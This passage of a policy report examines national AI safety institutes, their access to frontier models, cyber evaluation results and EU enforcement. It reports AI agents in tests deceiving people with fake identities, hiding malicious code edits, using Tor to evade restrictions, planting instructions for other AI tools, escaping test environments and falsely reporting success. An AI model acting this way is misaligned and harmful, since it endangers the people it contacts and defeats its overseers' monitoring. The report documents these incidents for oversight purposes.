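- a scorer, which marks the answers by a fixed rule or with an automated judge

Because the parts are separate, testers can run the same tasks on another company's model with little extra work, or replace the English tasks with Khmer ones and keep the rest of the evaluation.

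Several other national safety institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. They would like it to become the standard tool for public bodies, assurance firms and laboratories, which would make it cheaper to start a testing firm. It would also help British firms, which could hire people already trained on it.

Other middle powers can depend on Inspect fairly safely. Anyone can copy and change the code, so Britain couldn't take it away from an institute that already uses it. If AISI stopped maintaining Inspect, the institute would have to maintain its own copy, but this is much less work than writing a framework from scratch. However, a bug in a shared scorer could distort results in several countries at once.

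Inspect provides no design authority by itself, since an institute can use it just to run somebody else's tasks.

### Models are outgrowing the cyber tests

AISI has tested models long enough to measure change over time. The first Frontier AI Trends Report draws on two years of tests, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. In 2025, a model completed an expert-level task for the first time.

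By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could solve 73 percent of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. In these exercises, the attacker has to find and exploit a weakness to reach hidden data.

AISI also ran Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack takes human professionals about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, though it completed 22 on average, against 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

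*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview did better and was the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
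| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten runs, the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones could easily be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is unlikely to be.

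AISI now has a measurement problem, because a range cannot show which of two models is better if both solve it every time. AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", but the Astra models solved it in the first round of tests, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

Harder ranges may not solve this for long. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete without human help. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to gentic.news, an AI news site. At that rate, the length would double in the time specialists needed to build Zero Energy. AISI is struggling to keep its tests ahead of the models on a budget of £66 million, so smaller institutes are unlikely to manage it alone.

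AISI can do some of this work without any developer's permission. It compared open-weight models with closed ones on cyber tasks and reported that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

So if AISI lost all special access to closed models, it could still study unfiltered models about half a year behind the frontier. It would learn what attackers could soon do with free software, but too late to warn a developer before release. Half a year is also more than one doubling at the current estimate.

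### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's tests took harmful action against real people and organisations. AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. It had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. AISI later found 19 actions that went beyond the test, in ten of the runs.

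In the most serious incident, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change.

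The agent also sent people harmful files and tried to plant instructions where other AI coding tools might pick them up. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, which later agents found and used.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

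AISI's security staff discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July, when their monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The evaluation team began reviewing its activity within minutes, and AISI had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Staff then checked all 122 runs with automated scans and by hand.

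The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, however, and nobody noticed for three days. AISI was monitoring its network in general but had no system for watching the agents as they worked. The activity might have continued for longer if the agent had not used Tor.

AISI accepts part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, AISI's technical report lists five contributing factors, one of which was that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task's scope.

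The faulty prompts do not fully explain the agents' behavior, because agents behaved the same way in some runs with sound instructions. AISI does not know to what extent the agents treated the people they contacted as part of a fictional exercise. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only human caution prevented it. In one such case, besides the maintainer's, a member of the public became suspicious of the code and opened it in a secure, isolated environment.

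AISI announced several changes:

- Its cyber ranges will have the fine-grained network controls that its other evaluations already used, and staff will have to justify any internet access.
- New monitoring will follow each evaluation live and be able to block actions outside its scope.
- Staff will check that agents can solve each task by the intended route.
- AISI is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

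It also planned an outside review by METR. The head start in the Zero Energy test suggests that setup errors are still a problem, although that error did not lead agents to attack anyone.

The episode is good evidence that AISI is willing to publish. The incident report was public by 5 August, eight days after the alert, when Willison (2026) linked to it. AISI named the models and companies involved and described its own mistakes in detail. The finding was also valuable because AISI had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, and it could easily have missed them if it had tested only the filtered public versions.

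But the incident also shows that a tester with unfiltered models can itself be dangerous. Any other institute that asks developers for the same access will need people who can secure its systems and monitor its agents. This makes independent testing more expensive and gives developers a fair reason to refuse access to institutes that can't afford those staff.

### Alignment research

AISI has its own alignment team, but its largest contribution to the field so far may be the money it has raised for other researchers. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that began with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. Its staff reviewed over 800 applications from 42 countries and judged about 100 very promising, Irving wrote on social media. The fund was £13 million to £17 million short of what it needed to support them.

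New donors filled much of the gap. In February 2026 the government announced awards to 60 projects in eight countries, with over £27 million available (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). That averages about £450,000 per project, though individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million (AISI, *The Alignment Project*). Grant holders can also receive cloud computing, credits for using commercial models and advice from AISI's alignment researchers.

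The fund extends Britain's research capacity well beyond the people AISI could hire. It also gives university researchers computing power that most academic budgets don't cover. But about 40 applications that Irving's team thought very promising appear to have gone unfunded.

The effort may not continue on this scale. The February announcement promised a second round in summer 2026. AISI has since closed applications and says it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

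Irving and other AISI alignment researchers are among the founders of a new alignment research organisation, which aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. If much of AISI's alignment team moves there, the field will keep their expertise, but the British government will have fewer staff who can do alignment research or judge other people's.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that technical staff are AISI's most critical asset and that it should avoid stretching them by becoming a research funder. Reviewing 800 applications must have taken those staff a lot of time. Still, the 60 new projects seem worth it, especially as few other public bodies have staff who could tell a promising alignment proposal from a weak one.

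### Whether company money compromises the work

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft help pay for the Alignment Project, and AISI tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics can reasonably ask whether a body that takes companies' money will fund research that embarrasses them or report honestly on their products.

OpenAI's share is £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund and enough to pay for roughly 12 average projects. The February announcement gives no figures for Anthropic or Microsoft, so the three companies' combined share could be much larger. Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing, is another backer. The rest of the coalition includes British, Canadian and Australian public bodies and philanthropic and private investors.

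The companies do not appear to control who gets the money, because AISI's alignment team reviewed the applications. But one of the seven members of the fund's advisory board, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024 and became chair of its Safety and Security Committee. Another advisory board member works for Google DeepMind, which is not among the listed funders but has a research agreement with AISI.

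Companies could influence the research even without a veto. A team that hopes for another contribution may favor projects that companies find useful, such as better training methods, over projects that would help a regulator prove a model is unsafe. Grant holders who use free model credits also depend on the companies to keep providing them. AISI could address much of this concern by publishing the topics of the proposals it rejected along with those it funded.

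The case that the donations have softened AISI's testing is weaker. The donations fund outside researchers, while public money pays for the testers. Less than six months after the government announced OpenAI's contribution, AISI also published the July incident report, which was awkward for both Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI may still have kept quiet about something else, but an institute anxious to please its donors would probably have said less in that report.

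A newer British body, the AI Biosecurity Lab, will depend on the companies much more. The government announced the lab in October 2026, and HM Treasury says it will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits would be expensive to replace.

OpenAI's £5.6 million donation is less than 5 percent of the new money that the Treasury has promised AISI, so AISI could lose it without much difficulty. Early access to OpenAI's models with the filters off gives the company far more potential influence over AISI than the donation does, because AISI has no replacement for that access.

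## American limits on foreign testers' access in 2026

AISI's early access to American models used to depend only on the companies that made them, but during 2026 it came to depend on the US government as well. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. It reportedly dropped the request in October.

### Who could test Claude Mythos Preview

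Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected companies and agencies access through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems first. More than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched when it was announced, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

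AISI appears to be the only foreign safety institute that tested the model that month. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many other countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Some also wanted to run their own tests. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that European governments were asking for access to models like Mythos by mid-May.

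Governments without access soon had a partial substitute. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's cyber tests, was on general release by the end of April (Willison, 2026).

### The June ban on foreign users

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit new models for government safety tests 30 days before general release. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the order gives US agencies access to a model before any other "trusted partner".

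A week later Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was only for vetted partners. Anthropic said AISI and the US government had red-teamed the models before launch, according to Quartz (2026).

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

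The stated reason was national security, specifically a reported jailbreak. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes the technique as asking the model to read some code and identify the flaws. Anthropic said rival models would do the same. Export specialists also doubted that the Commerce Department could lawfully restrict a model that people use remotely, since nobody physically exports it.

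The British government spent the weekend lobbying for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

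On 26 June, the US government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a small group of American companies and agencies. It lifted the remaining restrictions four days later. AISI was using Mythos 5 again by late July.

### The White House's growing say over access

In late June the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, CNN's Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

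In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the latest frontier models (reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* reported that a White House official disputed this, saying that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

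Both accounts could be formally true. Compliance with the executive order is voluntary, but Anthropic had just lost all the customers of its best models for more than two weeks. After that, a company would think hard before refusing a White House request.

In August, officials and technology companies settled the details of the pre-release reviews. The reviews would apply only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had still not published the framework by 10 September.

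### The September request and its reversal

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not been able to test it before its release. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations did get access.

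The table shows how access to the three Mythos models differed between AISI and European bodies, including ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Model | AISI | European bodies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview (April) | Tested it in April | Governments still seeking access in May |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Tested it before launch and again in July | ENISA began testing on 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | No access before launch | ENISA had no access as of 10 September |

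At first this seemed like it might be one company's decision. The Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior administration official told Politico that the government made the request to ensure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also said that the government had asked "because they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White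 House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied Washington. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), AISI would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

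Narayan confirmed the news the following day. He was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI lacked access to Anthropic's newest model for longer than that, since Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days when The Telegraph reported the reversal.

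Several important facts remain unclear:

- When the White House made the request, and whether it put it in writing. If the request was the reason AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1, it must date from before September. Anthropic has not explained its decision, though it said at the launch that it was working with the US government to expand access.
- Whether OpenAI withheld anything. It declined to comment. On 22 September it launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the same day that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes a second refusal by Anthropic that month, but other coverage names only Mythos 5.1.
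- What the two governments agreed in October. AISI may now test alongside American agencies, or it may still have to wait for them to finish.

The American reviewers may also have come under closer political control. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre to report informally to a White House office. If political staff can decide when an American review is finished, they can also control when foreign testers begin theirs.

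### Why AISI's expertise did not protect its access

AISI was probably the foreign tester least likely to lose access, given its staff and its record of finding flaws. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks it has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Britain is also a close ally of the United States, and the two countries' institutes agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*.

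None of this gave AISI a right to test anything. It still needed the developer's consent and, by September, the US government's tolerance. Better tests make a developer more willing to cooperate, but they may do little to persuade a government that sees its lead in AI as a security asset.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expects more such limits. He argues that Washington could see a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". That judgment seems too strong, given that the administration backed down within weeks. But a smaller institute asking for the same access has less to offer and fewer ministers who can get a hearing in Washington.

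### How much the interruption mattered

Access came back quickly, which is the best reason not to overstate the episode's importance. The administration had also lifted the June ban in less than three weeks. But Britain did not control the timing in either case, and pre-release tests are unusually sensitive to delay. Outside testers of recent Anthropic models had about a week, so a 17-day hold can outlast the whole testing period. AISI can still study a model after its release, but by then people can exploit a flaw before it is fixed.

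AISI could also keep testing models that were already public, including Fable 5.1, which Anthropic describes as the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. Those safeguards, however, make a failed test hard to interpret. Public release also does not guarantee access, since even paying customers lost access to Fable 5 in June.

Once an institute has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw its copy, but open-weight models trail the frontier by about half a year.

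The American security argument is a serious one. A model that can find thousands of unknown flaws is dangerous while those flaws remain unfixed, and each extra organisation that holds an unfiltered version increases the risk that it will leak or do damage. AISI's July incident makes this worry more credible.

But the argument supports a short delay and stricter security conditions better than it supports keeping AISI out until after release. Private American organisations received Mythos 5.1, and it isn't obvious that all of them were more secure than AISI. Keeping out a skilled tester also creates a security risk for the United States, because AISI might have found a flaw that the American reviewers missed.

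### Ways to secure access

Britain could try to make its access more dependable through law, contracts, agreements between governments, computing deals or purchasing power. Most of these would help if a company were reluctant to give access, but few would help if the US government ordered it to withhold access.

EU law already allows the AI Office to require developers to provide access to general-purpose models for evaluation. Britain has no such power, and Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But if the US government forbade a company to share the model, the company might well give up the British market rather than defy its own government.

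AISI's agreements with developers are voluntary. A binding contract could require a developer to provide access to every major model for a fixed period and to challenge any government order that got in the way. Microsoft made a similar commitment in 2025, when it promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European cloud operations. A contract would probably not have helped in June, when Anthropic was under a formal directive. It might have helped in September, because the White House only made a request, and Anthropic could have replied that it was already bound to share the model.

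The 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes did not prevent the September request. At the G7 summit in June 2026, leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced models but reached no conclusion. Such a scheme would be more useful than a contract because the US government would be a party to it, although the administration could still change its mind.

A middle power could ask for testing rights in return for hosting American data centres. American developers want land, electricity and customers abroad, and Chatham House mentions data-centre projects in the United Arab Emirates and Norway that have Washington's backing. This approach looks promising because the US government wants such projects to succeed, so it would have its own reason to keep the bargain. But the host country would have to be willing to delay or cancel a valuable investment if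 it lost testing access.

Governments can also influence AI companies through what they buy, as the United States already does. On 5 June it directed its agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. Britain plans to use frontier AI to defend its own departments against cyberattacks, and it could refuse to buy any model that AISI had not tested. It would have more influence if it bought jointly with France, Germany and Canada, which Kendall named as partners on AI security. But buying more American AI also makes a country more vulnerable to a ban. When Anthropic shut off its models in June, British hospitals and financial firms lost tools they had built into their work.

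Some British companies, including BAE Systems, want to reduce that dependence by designing what they call a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". If they succeed, AISI could test that model without asking the US government, but it would still need permission to test other developers' models before release.

Agreeing in advance on the order of testing may be the most realistic improvement, though a modest one. The June executive order gives American agencies 30 days before release. If they took the first two weeks and then gave AISI access, the United States would still have time to start protecting its own systems, and AISI would have about two weeks for its tests.

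## The European Union, France, Germany and Switzerland

The European Union has the legal power over frontier developers that Britain lacks, but it has fewer people who can test a model. Its AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, order evaluations and restrict a model's sale. Schwab and colleagues found no middle power outside the EU that imposes a binding evaluation requirement on model developers.

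Much of the expertise the AI Office needs is in French state laboratories and in private groups that are often American or British.

### What developers must do

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California threshold. Article 55 requires developers of these models to:

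- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests that they document
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack

The code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Companies that don't sign can expect more information requests. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models as well, and to send the AI Office any resulting reports.

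The Act leaves most of the testing to developers and evaluators they choose. The AI Office reads the results and can run its own tests if it is not satisfied.

### How an ordered evaluation would proceed

The AI Office does not appear to have ordered an evaluation yet, but the procedure has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The steps come from Article 92 of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* reproduces, and from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026):

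1. The AI Office needs a reason. Either the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it has complied, or the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must also consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.
2. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards.
3. The Commission issues a decision that sets out what access it wants, for what purpose and by when.
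4. Its own staff or independent experts test the model.
5. If they find a violation or a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a violation.

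The access is broad on paper. It can include the model's parameters, its source code and the machines it runs on, and can extend to everything the developer's own employees can access. This is close to what the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asked companies to grant voluntarily. Developers must also remove technical obstacles that would seriously hamper the evaluation, which probably include safety filters. The Commission can require developers to turn off logging so that they don't learn the test questions and train their next models on them.

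No other public tester outside the United States and China seems to have rights like these. Companies give AISI access voluntarily, but a company that refuses the Commission access can be fined.

But the power may begin too late to replace the kind of testing AISI does. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release. On a plain reading, the AI Office can therefore ask for access to an unreleased model but cannot order it. The developer has to do the pre-release tests.

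The Commission would also have to protect business secrets, so it could not freely publish its findings. A European fine might not make the company hand over the model if the US government had forbidden the company to share it, as the government did in June. Schwab and colleagues discuss AI policy writer Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile in any case.

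### What the AI Office can do itself

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, most people in that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. AISI has more than twice as many technical staff, and they don't also have to enforce a law.

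Christoph calls the office significantly under-resourced and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The office does have some scientific expertise of its own. Its staff co-wrote a paper in *Science* on how much testing regulators should demand, according to the Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026). Its new lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

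But contractors build most of the tests. The AI Office put out a tender worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The tender text, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover particular risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation and wider social harms. The sixth covers software and cloud support for testing agents.

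FAR.AI, a Californian nonprofit, is leading the three-year weapons work, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners include SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. They will write threat scenarios with the AI Office, build tests and run red-teaming. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, has the contract for social harms.

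If all six contracts last three years, they will cost about €3 million a year, less than a twentieth of AISI's budget. The contracts will still be useful because the Commission will keep the new tests private, so developers won't be able to train on them.

Under this arrangement, the AI Office decides which risks matter and keeps the tests, but it depends on contractors to design them. It may struggle to update the tests by itself when the contracts end, and AISI's experience suggests that a good cyber test can become too easy within months.

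Computing power is a smaller problem, because a closed model runs on its developer's machines and the Commission can demand access to them. The Commission would need its own secure cluster only to hold a copy of a frontier model, and the AI Office does not appear to have such a cluster.

Independent experts could make up for some of the missing staff. The Commission can appoint them from a standing list or from its Scientific Panel, which it says has 60 members, most of them academics. Before appointing experts, it must consider their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This is stricter than AEF-1, whose employment question covers only the present.

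The rule may be awkward to apply because the best evaluators often work closely with developers. The panel includes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, two groups that rely on companies for access. It also includes Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI. If the Commission applied the rule very strictly, it could lose much of the expertise it needs.

The European Commission admits that most leading pre-release evaluators are outside the EU. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), it promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity that must cover cybersecurity and could extend to biology. The Commission aims to have it running by 2027, according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* (2026).

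The new body would have two roles that may conflict. It would evaluate models for developers who need an outside tester under the code of practice, and it would support the AI Office in supervising the same developers. A tester that wants companies to choose it has a reason to be lenient. The Commission could reduce this problem by paying for the tests itself or by assigning evaluators to companies.

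The standards for such evaluators were also still undecided that summer. The AI Office planned a mid-July workshop on how independent and qualified the evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

The action plan promises a separate platform for trying out AI in cyber defence by the end of 2026. Users will bring their own model access and pay their own costs, so the platform will not widen access to models. The Commission also plans guidance on what European bodies should do if a company or a foreign government cuts off their access.

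### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in summer 2026 were the AI Office's first real test. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. These requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the Scientific Panel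 held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

In early December the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It may open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The AI Office's investigation has so far relied on what the companies tell it. An answer to a formal request is better evidence than a voluntary report because a company can be fined if the answer is false or incomplete. Documents are also a sensible place to start, because the office wants to know how the agents got out and whether they reached any organisations in the EU, and testing the models again would not answer either question. To check the companies' account, investigators would need the original logs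 and people who could interpret them.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and formal powers as a fallback. These discussions can be quick and frank, but outsiders cannot judge whether they achieve anything.

The legal basis of the inquiries is also in dispute. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. Some lawyers doubt that it does, citing the exemption for research. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Article 55 gives this view some support because it covers risks that stem from a model's development. But that duty applies only to models that fall under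 the Act, so the answer may depend largely on whether the companies had already released the models involved.

If the lawyers are right, the AI Office has little power over internal testing, which is where both of these failures happened.

European testers have at least had some access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act* (Levy, 2026) reported in September that ENISA was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5 under the AI Act. These tests were probably voluntary, since Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos months earlier, before the AI Office could demand anything.

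The inquiries are not slow by the Commission's standards. In May, before the incidents, Christoph said the closest precedent for the AI Office's use of its powers was the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of that law taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, by which time an AI model can be two generations out of date.

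### France's INESIA

France's safety institute, INESIA, is a partnership of existing state bodies. The government launched it on 31 January 2025 under the prime minister's office for defence and national security and the economy ministry, without creating a new legal entity. It has four members, according to LNE (2025):

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
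- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing
- PEReN, a government team of data scientists that helps regulators examine online platforms

This structure gave France experienced staff from the first day. LNE alone has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, in areas such as language, images and robotics. Most of that work must predate today's frontier models, but the experience of careful measurement is still useful. But the staff still work for four organisations with other duties. ANSSI faced so much demand for AI assessments in August 2026 that it sought a contractor to review its approach to future assessments, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026).

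INESIA does not appear to have a published budget of its own. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) gives the nearest figure, €13.5 million for an Inria research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems. That sum funds research by one INESIA member, so it is a poor guide to what France spends on testing frontier models.

INESIA published its first work on 7 December 2026, nearly two years after its launch, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). INESIA and the AI Office had already taken part in the international network's joint tests.

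One report by ANSSI, Inria and PEReN covers what models can do in cybersecurity. The testers tried models on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and on a replica of a road tunnel. According to Boero (2026), in *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux*, models took control of the tunnel's fans but also reported successes they had not achieved. A tester who relied on the models' own accounts would have overestimated their abilities.

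The tunnel is a good example of what a national institute can add. Fans clear smoke from a tunnel during a fire, so an attacker who controlled them could endanger lives. ANSSI already advises the operators of critical systems and can tell them which weaknesses to fix.

Marchive (2026) reports in *IA et sécurité* that INESIA has also analysed the risks that advanced AI poses to national security, including faster automated attacks. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* describes work on the security of critical information systems. These publications suggest that France is strong in cybersecurity, but they are much weaker evidence that it can do alignment research.

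### Germany's planned institute

Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI Security Institute (DE-AISI). The institute is supposed to analyse the abilities and risks of advanced models and work with other countries on common standards. According to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026), the idea gained attention during a public debate about whether criminals could use Claude Mythos against German banks.

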